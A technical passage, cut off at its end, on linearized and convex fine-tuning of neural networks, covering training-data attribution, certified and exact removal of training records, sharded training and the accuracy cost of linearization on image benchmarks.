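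In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found a more serious limit in long runs. They trained a language model with 86 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic for 30,518 steps. As the method worked backwards, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. At 0.4%, that compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$ over the run, while single precision can't represent numbers above about $10^{38}$. In the end, 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Clipping the derivative kept the scores finite, but their correlation with retraining was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

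The method worked well over short stretches. In four windows of 100 steps on a model with 152 million weights, the typical correlation was at least 0.86, and in three of them at least 0.99. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies related methods that also follow the training run, and likewise identifies the run's length, along with the learning rate, as governing the approximation's error. The Gemma-2B result was for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning runs are often short, so the failure over 30,000 steps may not matter much for them.

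### What convexity still adds

If differentiation through training works, a developer can keep the more accurate ordinary network and still explain its answers. This is probably the better choice when the developer needs to explain only a few disputed outputs of one model and has a complete record of a short training run.

But the explanation applies only to that run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rankings were nearly uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Broader patterns did carry over, such as which kinds of data contained the most sensitive blocks.

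The three-example problem shows that an example's effect can also depend on the training order when a linearized model stops early. After one pass in the order A, B, C with a learning rate of 0.2, dropping A's error term lowers the final weight by 0.02, but in the order C, B, A, dropping it raises the weight by 0.06. Each figure is correct for its own run. At the optimum, removing A raises the weight by 0.095 whatever the order, so only this figure describes A's effect independently of a particular run. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging over many seeds gives the effect for the training procedure in general, but each additional seed requires another run and another backward pass.

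Convexity also allows exact answers for large removals. The group formula is as accurate for half the dataset as for one example, while a derivative taken with all the data present becomes less reliable as more data is removed. Lee and colleagues found that the local scores of their worked arithmetic examples averaged close to zero, because helpful and harmful blocks largely cancelled out. But when they left out all the worked examples during a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random removal of the same size.

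The computational savings depend on the size of the problem. For a linear head, or whenever the kernel matrix fits in memory, a single matrix inverse is enough for all the training examples and test inputs. For a larger linearized network, each test input needs its own linear solve, which may take as much computation as training the model. K-FAC is much faster but is only approximate.

An auditor can also use the gradient check to test a claimed effect. Suppose a developer claims that removing C would give a weight of 1.224. On the remaining data, the gradient at that weight is 0.694 instead of zero, so the claim is wrong. The correct weight is $7/6$, where the gradient is zero. The same check applies to deletions carried out for data owners. For an ordinary network, the only comparable check is to retrain it without the example.

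## Removing training data from a finished model

A developer can undo a whole adaptation by restoring a saved copy of the earlier weights or, if the adaptation is stored in separate weights, by discarding them. A linearized model always keeps its weight change $\delta$ separate from the pretrained weights, so setting $\delta$ to zero restores the pretrained model's outputs exactly. A developer can remove LoRA's small matrices in the same way, although training them isn't a convex problem.

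Convexity matters when a developer has to remove the influence of one person's records from a model while keeping the rest of its training. Every saved version trained on those records also carries their influence, so a developer who keeps old versions for rollback has to remove that influence from each affected version or delete it.

### One Newton step

Exact removal gives the weights that retraining without the deleted data would give. With squared error, the leave-one-out formula already does this. Guo and colleagues use a more general method that also works for other smooth convex losses. It takes one step of Newton's method on the remaining data:

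$$w^- = w - H^{-1} \nabla L'(w).$$

Here $L'$ is the objective without the deleted examples, and $H$ is its Hessian at the current weights $w$. With squared error, the step reaches the new optimum exactly. In the three-example problem, removing C changes the weight from $11/7$ to $7/6$. If the owner of A then requests deletion too, a second step changes the weight to $6/5$, the same as training on B alone. Handling the requests in the opposite order gives the same result, and only rounding error accumulates.

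Guo and colleagues simplify the step by assuming that the old model was at its optimum. The gradients of the remaining and the deleted data then cancel, so the developer needs to compute only the gradient of the deleted example. This saves a pass over the data, but it keeps any error left by stopping training early. Starting from 1.5 instead of $11/7$, the simplified step for removing C gives 1.083, while the full step, which uses the gradient on A and B, still gives $7/6$.

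The developer can compute the Hessian in advance, but the number of operations needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. For a linear head with 2,048 features per label, the inversion takes about nine billion operations, which a GPU can do in a fraction of a second. For all 24 million weights of a ResNet-50, it would take more than $10^{22}$. Guo and colleagues therefore apply the method to linear classifiers, either on raw pixels or on the frozen features of a larger network.

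### What the step leaves behind

In logistic regression, which is cross-entropy with two labels, the Newton step misses the new optimum slightly. Guo and colleagues bound the gradient residual that remains. If no example's features have length above 1 and the penalty is $\lambda n/2$ times the squared size of the weights, the residual after one deletion from $n$ examples is at most

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}.$$

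For $n = 50{,}001$, this bound is 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 20 at $\lambda = 0.001$. Dividing by the guaranteed curvature, $\lambda(n-1)$, gives distances from the retrained weights of at most 0.0004 and 0.4, respectively.

Even a distance as small as 0.0004 can reveal that a record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a regression in which each training record has a feature that no other record has. With a ridge penalty, retraining without a record gives its feature a weight of exactly zero. If an approximate removal leaves a weight of 0.0001 instead, anyone who looks at the weights can tell that the record was once present. The direction of the gradient residual can leak information in the same way.

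Certified removal therefore compares probabilities instead of distances. Training has to include some randomness, so that removal and retraining each produce a range of possible models. For every set $T$ of models, the definition requires

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(\text{removal gives a model in } T)}{P(\text{retraining gives a model in } T)} \le e^{\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ the two are indistinguishable. With $\epsilon = 1$ no outcome is more than 2.72 times as likely under one as under the other, so an observer who starts with even odds can never become more than 73% sure which of the two happened. A looser version allows a small additional probability $\delta$ that the bound fails. (This $\delta$ is a standard symbol and has nothing to do with the weight change.)

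The definition of certified removal comes from differential privacy, which applies the same bound to the models trained with and without any given example. A differentially private model needs no removal step because it hardly depends on any single record. But the noise this requires usually lowers accuracy a lot. Certified removal can use less noise, since it only has to hide the influence that remains after the Newton step.

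### Hiding the remainder

Guo and colleagues add the noise before training. The developer draws a random vector $b$ and adds $b \cdot w$ to the objective, which moves the optimum. If the weights after a deletion leave a gradient residual $u$ in this objective, they are the exact optimum of the same objective with $b - u$ in place of $b$. If $b - u$ was almost as likely a draw as $b$, an observer who doesn't know $b$ can't tell an approximate removal from retraining with a different draw.

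With Gaussian noise, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the standard deviation must be about 4.4 times the bound on the residual. In the example above, this is 0.88 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 88 at $\lambda = 0.001$. A weaker penalty also lets the same tilt move the weights further, so in the flattest direction the noise can shift them by about 0.0018 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1.8 at $\lambda = 0.001$.

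The noise also makes auditing harder. An auditor needs the noise $b$ to run the gradient check, but anyone who knows $b$ can compute the residual it is meant to hide. The developer can show $b$ to a trusted auditor but can't publish it. Exact removal with squared error avoids this conflict because it needs no noise.

The residuals of successive deletions add up, so the bound after $T$ separate deletions is $T$ times the bound for one. Deleting $m$ examples in one step multiplies the single-deletion bound by about $m^2$, because the step uses the same Hessian for all of them. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and 50,001 examples, the bound is 2 for ten separate deletions and 20 for deleting all ten at once. The developer keeps a running total and, once it exceeds what the noise can mask, fully retrains the model with a new $b$ at the next request.

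In practice, Guo and colleagues add up a tighter bound calculated from the actual data and the size of each Newton step. On MNIST's handwritten 3s and 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst case, so the model could support that many more deletions before retraining. The true residual was much smaller still. Oddly shaped digits moved the weights most, so they were the hardest to remove.

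Their timings show how much faster a removal is than retraining:

| Task | Features | One removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | Raw pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN, types of scene | Image network trained on public data | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST, film reviews | Language model trained on public text | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN, house numbers | Differentially private image network | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

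On LSUN, with a million training images, the classifier could support more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. That drop raises the error rate by almost half, though Guo and colleagues call it small. Retraining the same classifier takes two minutes, so a developer who can collect requests for a week at a time would do better to retrain weekly and keep the accuracy. The Newton step is more attractive when requests arrive constantly and each needs an immediate answer, or when the developer uses squared error and doesn't lose accuracy to the noise.

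### When weights are as numerous as examples

Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound gets smaller as the dataset grows, which is reassuring if the number of weights stays fixed. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the number of weights $p$ grows in proportion to the number of examples $n$. They conclude that one Newton step is then not enough, even to delete a single example, but that two are.

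The reason is the amount of noise. After one step, the weights are typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the retrained ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. To satisfy the ratio test, Zou and colleagues add noise whose typical length is $p/\epsilon$ times that distance. With features scaled so that the outputs stay at a constant size, the noise changes a prediction by about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{p}{\epsilon} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{p}{\epsilon n}.$$

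If $p$ grows with $n$, this never shrinks, so the noise damages the model no matter how much data there is. A second Newton step reduces the distance to about $1/n$, so the damage disappears as the dataset grows.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* by Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same update. It replaces the ratio test with a requirement that telling the two kinds of model apart be at least as hard as telling whether a number was drawn from a standard bell curve or from the same curve shifted by $\epsilon$. Gaussian noise that passes this test has a typical length proportional to $\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, so one step is enough. The two results are compatible because they certify different things. A developer who claims certified removal has to say which test the model passes, since the number of steps and the amount of noise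 both depend on it.

We can conclude little from either result about a whole linearized network. Both assume that $p$ grows in a fixed ratio to $n$, and Zou and colleagues also assume Gaussian features. A linearized ResNet-50 trained on Oxford Flowers has more than 20,000 weights per image, and its tangent features come from a trained network. This limitation doesn't matter with squared error, because a single step is exact and leaves no error to hide.

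### Releasing a new model after every deletion

If a company publishes an updated model after each removal request, observers can compare the successive models. Certifying each model separately isn't enough, because if each release has fresh, independent noise, someone who collects the releases can average much of the noise away.

*Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) certifies the whole series of releases, even if people decide what to delete after seeing earlier ones. It compares independent noise with a random walk, in which each release keeps the earlier noise and adds a little more. With the random walk, a new release exposes only the change in the remainder since the previous release. When records are deleted one at a time, the bound on this change after $m$ deletions is of order $m/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $m^2/n^2$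 for the full remainder.

For a long series of $M$ deletions, independent noise needs about $M/5$ times the variance needed to certify a single release after all $M$, while the random walk needs about the same variance as that single release. With a thousand deletions, the standard deviation of independent noise would be about 14 times that of the single release. On 24,000 credit records with 16 deletions, the random walk also kept the released models closer to the retrained ones throughout. But this test used a logistic regression with only six weights, and the theory assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow.

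No guarantee of this kind, even for exact removal, takes back information from someone who already has the old model. If each example has one output, anyone with the weights from before and after a deletion can multiply their difference by the old curvature matrix to get a multiple of the deleted example's tangent features. Kuang and Xia guarantee that the series of releases looks like one produced by retraining, but a series of retrained models reveals the same difference.

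### Removal from a whole linearized network

The developer can't invert the Hessian of a whole network but can still find the Newton step by training. *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called Mixed-Linear Forgetting, which divides the data into core data, which nobody will ask to delete, and user data, which somebody might. Ordinary training on the core data produces the core weights (the earlier $w_0$). The method then linearizes the network around these weights, and the user data affect only the weight change $\delta$, which the paper calls the user weights. Setting the user weights to zero deletes all the user data at once.

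To delete only some of it, the developer needs the step $H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient on the remaining user data. This step is the minimum of another convex problem:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} v^\top H v - g^\top v.$$

Setting the gradient of this expression to zero gives $Hv = g$. Because the model is linear in its weights and the loss is quadratic, computing $v^\top H v$ only requires multiplying each image's tangent features by $v$. A modified forward pass does this with about twice the computation of a normal one, so the developer can find $v$ by stochastic gradient descent without building $H$. Golatkar and colleagues compute $g$ exactly, with one pass over the remaining data, and estimate the curvature from batches. Estimating $g$ from batches as well amounts to further fine-tuning on the remaining data. With the same number of steps, this left more information about the removed data in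 the weights and gave a higher test error than computing $g$ exactly.

Stochastic gradient descent only approximates $v$, so Golatkar and colleagues finish by adding random noise to the weights. They tested the method on a linearized ResNet-50 and six image datasets, deleting 10% of the training images in ten requests, each starting from the result of the previous one. Each request needed two or three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, which makes removal 16 to 25 times as fast.

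They then compared the result with a model retrained without the deleted images. They measured the error on the deleted, remaining and test images, the distance between the two models' outputs, and the success of an attack that guesses from a model's confidence whether it was trained on an image. They also measured how quickly each model relearned the deleted images, which is a harder test to pass because it uses all the weights. On all these measures, the model after removal behaved like the retrained one, while the same network with noise but no removal step did not.

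A model that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to a better attack, so Golatkar and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the information about the deleted data that remains in the weights. The bound falls with more noise, more optimization steps and larger batches, and rises with the fraction of data deleted and the number of weights. More steps can't reduce it to zero, because the part due to batch sampling remains.

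The bound is unlikely to explain why two or three passes worked so well. The part that depends on the number of steps $\tau$ shrinks as

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)^{\tau},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number. If $\kappa$ were 1,482, the higher of Achille and colleagues' two measurements, reducing this part by a factor of 2.7 would take about 2.2 million steps, and three passes over a dataset of this size take at most a few thousand. The evidence that a few passes are enough therefore comes from the experiments. An auditor could get more direct evidence from the gradient residual on the remaining data, provided the developer discloses the weights before adding noise.

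The choice of core data also matters. On a dataset of aircraft types, Golatkar and colleagues added 30% of the aircraft images to the core data, assuming nobody would ask to delete them. The resulting model was more accurate than one with only ImageNet as core data, and less information remained after a deletion. A company with both licensed and customer data could therefore train the core weights on the licensed data. But the guarantee fails if someone later has a valid claim to delete an image from the core data.

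### Subtracting a shard

A developer can avoid approximation altogether by limiting in advance what each record can influence. Liu and colleagues divide the data into separate parts, called shards, and train one linearized vision transformer on each, all from the same pretrained weights. They then average the weight changes. Because the model is linear in its weights, this gives the same outputs as running all $N$ models and averaging their outputs:

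$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{\text{lin}}(x; w_0 + \delta_i) = f_{\text{lin}}\!\left(x;\, w_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i\right).$$

To delete a record, the developer subtracts the weight change trained on the record's shard and rescales the remaining weight changes. This removes all influence of that shard's data from the combined weights, without adding noise or computing a Hessian. It works even if training on each shard stopped far from the optimum, because the other weight changes were trained without the record.

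So the guarantee comes from the separation, and linearity makes it possible to run the result as a single model. SISA, an earlier method by Bourtoule and colleagues, separates the data in the same way but trains ordinary networks. The developer has to keep all of them and run each one for every new input. Averaging the weights of ordinary networks instead is cheap to run, but the averaged network's outputs have no fixed relation to those of its parts. Liu and colleagues compared this kind of averaging with their own on seven image datasets:

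| Number of shards | Averaged linearized models, mean accuracy (%) | Averaged ordinary models, mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.3 | 72.2 |
| 25 | 78.5 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 75.7 | 62.2 |

Smaller shards make removal more precise but reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the task. Going from 10 to 50 shards reduced the linearized model's accuracy from 95.0% to 93.3% on Caltech-256, and from 58.4% to 41.5% on Stanford Cars. With 50 shards, the averaged ordinary models reached only 8.4% on Stanford Cars.

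With 50 shards, Liu and colleagues could drop 25 and lose 4.0% in accuracy. But dropping a shard to delete one record also discards the shard's other records, and about 34 random deletion requests are enough to affect half the shards. They acknowledge that dropping shards doesn't scale, and suggest retraining the affected shard on its remaining records. In their experiments, this was up to 50 times as fast as retraining on everything. Deleting half the dataset this way reduced accuracy by 6.2%.

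When both methods simply dropped shards, the linearized models were 11.0% more accurate than SISA on average. Liu and colleagues, citing Koch and Soll, also note that sharding in either method harms rare classes most when the data are very unbalanced, since each shard may contain only a few examples of those classes.

The averaged model differs from the one trained on all the data together, and it depends on how the developer divided the data into shards. In the three-example problem with $\lambda = 1$, training on A and B gives $7/6$ and training on C gives 2, so the average is 1.583. If A and C share a shard and B is trained alone, the average is 1.433. The optimum for all three examples is 1.571. An auditor who wants to reproduce the result therefore needs a list of which examples went into each shard.

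### Removal after the training data are gone

The Newton step needs the curvature on the remaining data, but a company may have deleted its dataset or bought the model from someone else. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates the curvature from a substitute dataset with similar statistics. The method still needs the records being removed, but not the rest of the original data. At the optimum, the gradient on the remaining data is the negative of the gradient on the removed records, so the developer can calculate it from those records alone.

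The substitute data makes the step less accurate, so Basaran and colleagues add more noise the further its distribution is from the original data's. Their proof assumes a strongly convex loss and a known distance between the two distributions. Without the original data, the developer has to estimate that distance from the model and the substitute data, and Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee.

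With squared error and a linear head, a developer who stores the curvature matrix $G^\top G + \lambda I$ can delete the training data and still remove a record exactly when its owner supplies it again. The matrix contains all the information about the other records that the removal step requires, and for 2,048 features it takes up only 17 megabytes in single precision. However, the matrix comes from personal data, so storing it may create further obligations.

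### Certified removal without convexity

Differentially private training can also provide a removal certificate, and it works for ordinary networks because it doesn't require convexity. The usual method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to every update, so no single record can have much influence on the final weights. A guarantee for one record weakens when several must be removed. To cover ten removals in their comparison on house numbers, Guo and colleagues trained the private network ten times as strictly as the final guarantee required.

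Liu and colleagues measured how private training affects linearized and ordinary models. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, they trained the last attention block at several privacy levels. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with a linear head for comparison:

| Privacy level | Linearized block | Ordinary block | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 1$ (strictest) | 46.3 | 11.0 | 44.9 |
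| $\epsilon = 3$ | 72.2 | 57.4 | 72.1 |
| $\epsilon = 8$ | 82.2 | 77.2 | 82.1 |

The linearized block did much better than the ordinary one, especially under strict privacy. But it was hardly better than the linear head, which has far fewer weights for the noise to disturb. A developer who needs a private model can therefore get most of the benefit from the simplest convex method.

Kuang and Xia cite a 2025 method by Koloskova and colleagues that uses noisy fine-tuning to certify the removal of data from ordinary neural networks after training. This weakens the argument that certified removal requires a convex model. The method doesn't provide exact removal, though, because an ordinary network has no single set of retrained weights to match.

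### What removal doesn't reach

None of these methods for linearized models and linear heads removes a record's influence on the pretrained weights. For networks pretrained on private data, Guo and colleagues propose making the pretrained network differentially private. The total $\epsilon$ is then the $\epsilon$ for the private network plus the $\epsilon$ for removal from the linear classifier on top. On images of house numbers, with a total $\epsilon$ of about 0.1, this reached 71.2% accuracy, while a network trained with differential privacy throughout reached 22.7%. The approach must be planned before pretraining, which rules out most existing models.

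Deleted data can also still affect the model through settings chosen before the deletion. Suppose a developer of the three-example model chooses between $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$ by picking the one with the smaller sum of squared leave-one-out errors. With A, B and C, the sums are 9.11 and 8.58, so the developer picks $\lambda = 1$. Removing C exactly then gives a weight of $7/6$, or 1.167. Without C from the start, the sums would have been 2.89 and 4.04, so the developer would have picked $\lambda = 0.5$ and the weight would have been 1.273.

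The removal is exact for the stated objective, but the objective still reflects C. The same applies to the decision to stop adding data, the choice of which layers to train, and an output layer that the developer trained on the user data before linearizing. A developer can avoid this by making these choices using data that nobody will ask to delete. Otherwise, the developer has to repeat the selection after each deletion and retrain whenever the choices change.

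## What linearization costs in accuracy and computation

The tangent features of a linearized model never change during training. Exact removal and the other guarantees rely on this, but it also prevents the model from learning to detect anything the pretrained network doesn't already respond to.

One weight is enough to show the difference. Suppose pretraining left $b = 0$ in

$$f(x; b) = \max(0, x - b),$$

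and the new task has inputs 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 with targets 0, 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary gradient descent can move $b$ to 1, which shifts the kink and fits all four examples exactly. For positive inputs, the linearized model outputs $x - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in $b$, and its kink stays at zero. Without a penalty, the best fit is $\delta = 0.875$, which gives outputs of −0.375, 0.125, 1.125 and 2.125. For negative inputs the tangent feature is zero, so no value of $\delta$ changes the output.

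A linearized network is far more flexible than this example because it can combine millions of tangent features, but the pretrained weights still determine which units are on for any given image. In the kernel form, this limit appears as a fixed measure of similarity between images. If photographs of two aircraft types have nearly the same tangent features, the linearized model needs large weight changes to tell them apart, which the penalty discourages. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the features.

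Linearization loses the most accuracy when the starting weights contain nothing useful. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) trained vision transformers from random weights on eight image tasks. Their smallest network, ViT-B/32, reached an average accuracy of 48.5% with ordinary training and 27.8% when linearized. Their largest network did better when linearized (24.8%) than with ordinary training (18.0%), probably because the ordinary version overfitted. Convex fine-tuning therefore depends on good pretrained weights even more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

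### Three changes that narrowed the gap

Pretrained weights alone don't make a linearized network accurate. Achille and colleagues tested an earlier method by Mu and colleagues on ten image datasets. The method's median test error was 47% higher than ordinary fine-tuning's, compared with 71% higher for a plain linear head. Achille and colleagues' own method, LQF, reduced this gap to 12% by changing the loss, the optimizer and the activation function.

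Squared error with rescaled targets contributed most, because it avoids the saturated softmax. K-FAC preconditioning came second, because it brings a run closer to the optimum in the time available.

The third change was to replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which helped on most datasets but less than the other two changes. When a ReLU is off for an image, its output and slope are both zero, so the weights feeding it have tangent features of zero for that image. The unit may switch on later in ordinary training as the weights move, but in a linearized model, a unit that is off for every training image stays untrained. A leaky ReLU has a small slope on the negative side. If that slope is 0.1 in the one-weight example, the tangent feature for negative inputs is −0.1 instead of zero, so those inputs can affect the fit. The linear approximation is also more accurate near the kink because the slope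 changes less.

### Accuracy on ten image datasets

The table gives the test errors that Achille and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth column is for a linear head trained with the LQF changes, and the last is for a plain linear head.

| Dataset | Ordinary (%) | LQF, whole network (%) | LQF, head only (%) | Plain head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 15.7 |
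| MIT-67 | 20.5 | 20.7 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 |
| Malaria cells | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 13.8 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 9.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 19.6 | 24.0 | 29.1 | 29.2 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 14.5 | 34.5 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| Stanford Cars | 9.6 | 27.1 | 39.2 | 47.3 |

The linearized network's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the ordinary network's on everyday objects, indoor scenes, pets and flowers, but it made 2.4 times as many errors on aircraft and 2.8 times as many on cars. Achille and colleagues attribute these larger gaps to the tasks' distance from ImageNet. A first-order approximation holds near the pretrained weights, and a task unlike the pretraining task may require moving far from them.

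"LQF: Linear Quadratic Fine-Tuning" describes LQF as comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on all five datasets with broad categories, including the two medical ones. That is too generous for chest X-rays, where the error rate rose from 4.6% to 7.1%. That is 54% more errors, and a device manufacturer with a fixed acceptance threshold might be unable to ship the model. A later run with Adam and a wider search over settings reduced the error rate only to 6.6%.

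A different way of summarizing the image recovered much of the loss on the hardest datasets. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a list of feature values for each region of the image, and the network normally averages these lists over all regions. Bilinear pooling computes the covariance of the features instead, which preserves information about which features occur together in the same region. This helps to separate similar categories, and the linearized network gained far more from it than the ordinary one (test errors in per cent):

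| Dataset | Linearized | Linearized, bilinear | Ordinary | Ordinary, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 24.0 | 17.1 | 19.6 | 17.0 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 34.5 | 29.2 | 14.5 | 15.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 27.1 | 16.3 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

The gap on birds almost disappeared, but the error on aircraft was still nearly twice as high. Bilinear pooling keeps the training problem convex because the model is still linear in its weight change. However, a full covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so the output layer would grow about a thousandfold unless the developer first reduced the number of features. Achille and colleagues give no result for a linear head on the same pooled features, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required linearizing the rest of the network.

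With only a few training images per category, the linearized network usually did better than the ordinary one, though Aircraft was again the exception. Achille and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network can memorize a small dataset through accidental patterns, while the linearized one has less freedom to do so. This is plausible, but they also trained the two networks with different losses, using cross-entropy for the ordinary one and squared error for the linearized one. In a separate test, they found that ordinary networks do better with squared error when examples are scarce. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the loss, which a developer can change without linearizing the network.

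### Larger networks and better pretraining

Liu and colleagues linearized ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and trained either its last seven blocks or only the last one. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | Linear head (%) | Ordinary, 1 block (%) | Linearized, 1 block (%) | Ordinary, 7 blocks (%) | Linearized, 7 blocks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
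| MIT-67 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 88.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 94.0 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 94.7 |
| Stanford Dogs | 90.7 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 84.8 | 91.6 |
| CUB-200 | 87.7 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 58.2 | 69.9 | 62.2 | 77.7 | 60.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 57.4 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 75.6 | 71.3 |
| Average | 81.6 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 84.5 |

With seven blocks, linearization reduced accuracy by an average of one percentage point across seven datasets. The linearized model was 1.7 to 6.8 points better on five of them, 4.3 points worse on cars and 17.2 points worse on aircraft. Without the aircraft dataset, its average accuracy would have been higher, at 88.5% compared with 86.9% for the model without linearization. The average therefore mostly reflects which datasets were included, and a developer can't use it to predict the change in accuracy on a new task.

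The ordinary networks in this comparison were also weaker than they could have been. Training seven blocks instead of one lowered their accuracy on Stanford Dogs from 91.2% to 84.8%, which looks like overfitting. Choosing the better number of blocks for each dataset and method would shrink the linearized model's lead on the first five datasets to between 0.1 and 1.2 points. On cars and aircraft, the best ordinary transformer reached 75.6% and 77.7%, while the much smaller ResNet-50 of Achille and colleagues had reached 90.4% and 85.5%. Liu and colleagues used no data augmentation and trained only part of the network, so their gaps on these two datasets probably understate how much accuracy linearization loses.

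On aircraft, training more blocks raised the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.8 points but lowered the linearized network's by 1.7 points. One would expect this if the task requires new features, because training more blocks lets the ordinary network learn them but only gives the linearized network more of the features it already had.

Changing the pretraining can affect accuracy more than any of this. Liu and colleagues compared two smaller transformers pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs, one to fill in hidden parts of each image and the other to predict its label. After linearized fine-tuning, the first reached 62.3% accuracy on Stanford Dogs and the second 90.8%. On MIT-67, where the categories overlap less with ImageNet's labels, they reached 67.5% and 77.7%. Adding a stage of pretraining on images and their captions raised the large transformer's accuracy on MIT-67 from 89.3%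 to 91.8%.

Experiments with CLIP, a family of networks that learn to match images with captions, provide further evidence that strong pretraining narrows the accuracy gap between linearized and ordinary fine-tuning. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned three CLIP vision transformers on eight tasks, including textures, satellite images, traffic signs and car models. Ordinary fine-tuning was consistently the most accurate on single tasks, but the linearized networks came close in most cases, and the gap shrank as the networks grew. The researchers suggest that each weight in a larger network has to change less to fit the training examples, so the network stays closer to its linear approximation.

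The experiments on ResNet-50 and on transformers date from 2020 and 2023. A more recent comparison comes from Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*. They used the same three CLIP networks and eight tasks, but mainly reported the accuracy of models that combine all eight updates. They also gave the share of its single-task accuracy that each combined model kept, and dividing one figure by the other gives a rough single-task average:

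| CLIP network | Fine-tuned separately, apparently without linearization (%) | Linearized, estimated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 90.9 | 88 |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.4 | 90 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.8 | 93 |

If these estimates are about right, linearizing the largest network lowers accuracy by around one point on average. But this is another average, and the eight tasks don't include aircraft. The original CLIP networks came out in 2021, so even the 2026 comparison is only indirect evidence about current vision models. Better pretraining would presumably keep narrowing the gap on common kinds of images, but a developer would have to measure it for an unusual industrial or medical task.

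### When a linear head is enough

A linear head gives the same kind of guarantees with far less computation, so a developer should compare a fully linearized network with both a linear head and an ordinary network.

On ResNet-50, the whole linearized network beat the plain head on nine of the ten datasets and closed about half to all of the gap between the head and ordinary fine-tuning. The best case was Flowers, where the error was 13.6% for the plain head and 7.1% for both linearized and ordinary fine-tuning. On malaria cells, linearization reduced the error from 6.4% to 4.1%, compared with 3.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

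Some of that improvement didn't require tangent features. The LQF changes alone reduced the head's error from 13.6% to 9.7% on flowers and from 54.2% to 43.8% on aircraft, but they increased its error on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs. A fair comparison would therefore use the better of the two heads for each dataset. Compared with that head, linearizing the rest of the network still removed about a fifth of the errors on aircraft and almost a third on cars.

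Stanford Dogs is the exception, with an error of 9.9% for the plain head, 12.4% for the linearized network and 13.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. The dataset takes its photographs from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had already learned to distinguish the breeds, and training more weights could only disturb useful features. On the transformer, by contrast, the head's accuracy was 90.7%, slightly below the linearized model's 91.6% and 91.9%.

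With the stronger pretrained network, tangent features also added less accuracy on other datasets. On the five datasets closest to ImageNet, the transformer's linear head was within 1.6 points of the better linearized model. Linearization helped more on the remaining two. On cars, linearizing seven blocks raised accuracy from 57.4% to 71.3%, compared with 75.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. On aircraft, the best linearized model was four points above the linear head but still more than 15 points below the ordinary network.

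Tangent features are therefore worth the extra work when the head misses something that the pretrained network's lower layers already contain. A developer can check for this by training a head and an ordinary network first. If they are about equally accurate, linearization has nothing to recover. If the ordinary network is much better, the developer has to train the linearized network to find out how much of the difference it recovers. It may recover most of it, as on flowers, or very little, as with the transformer on aircraft.

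### Running a linearized network

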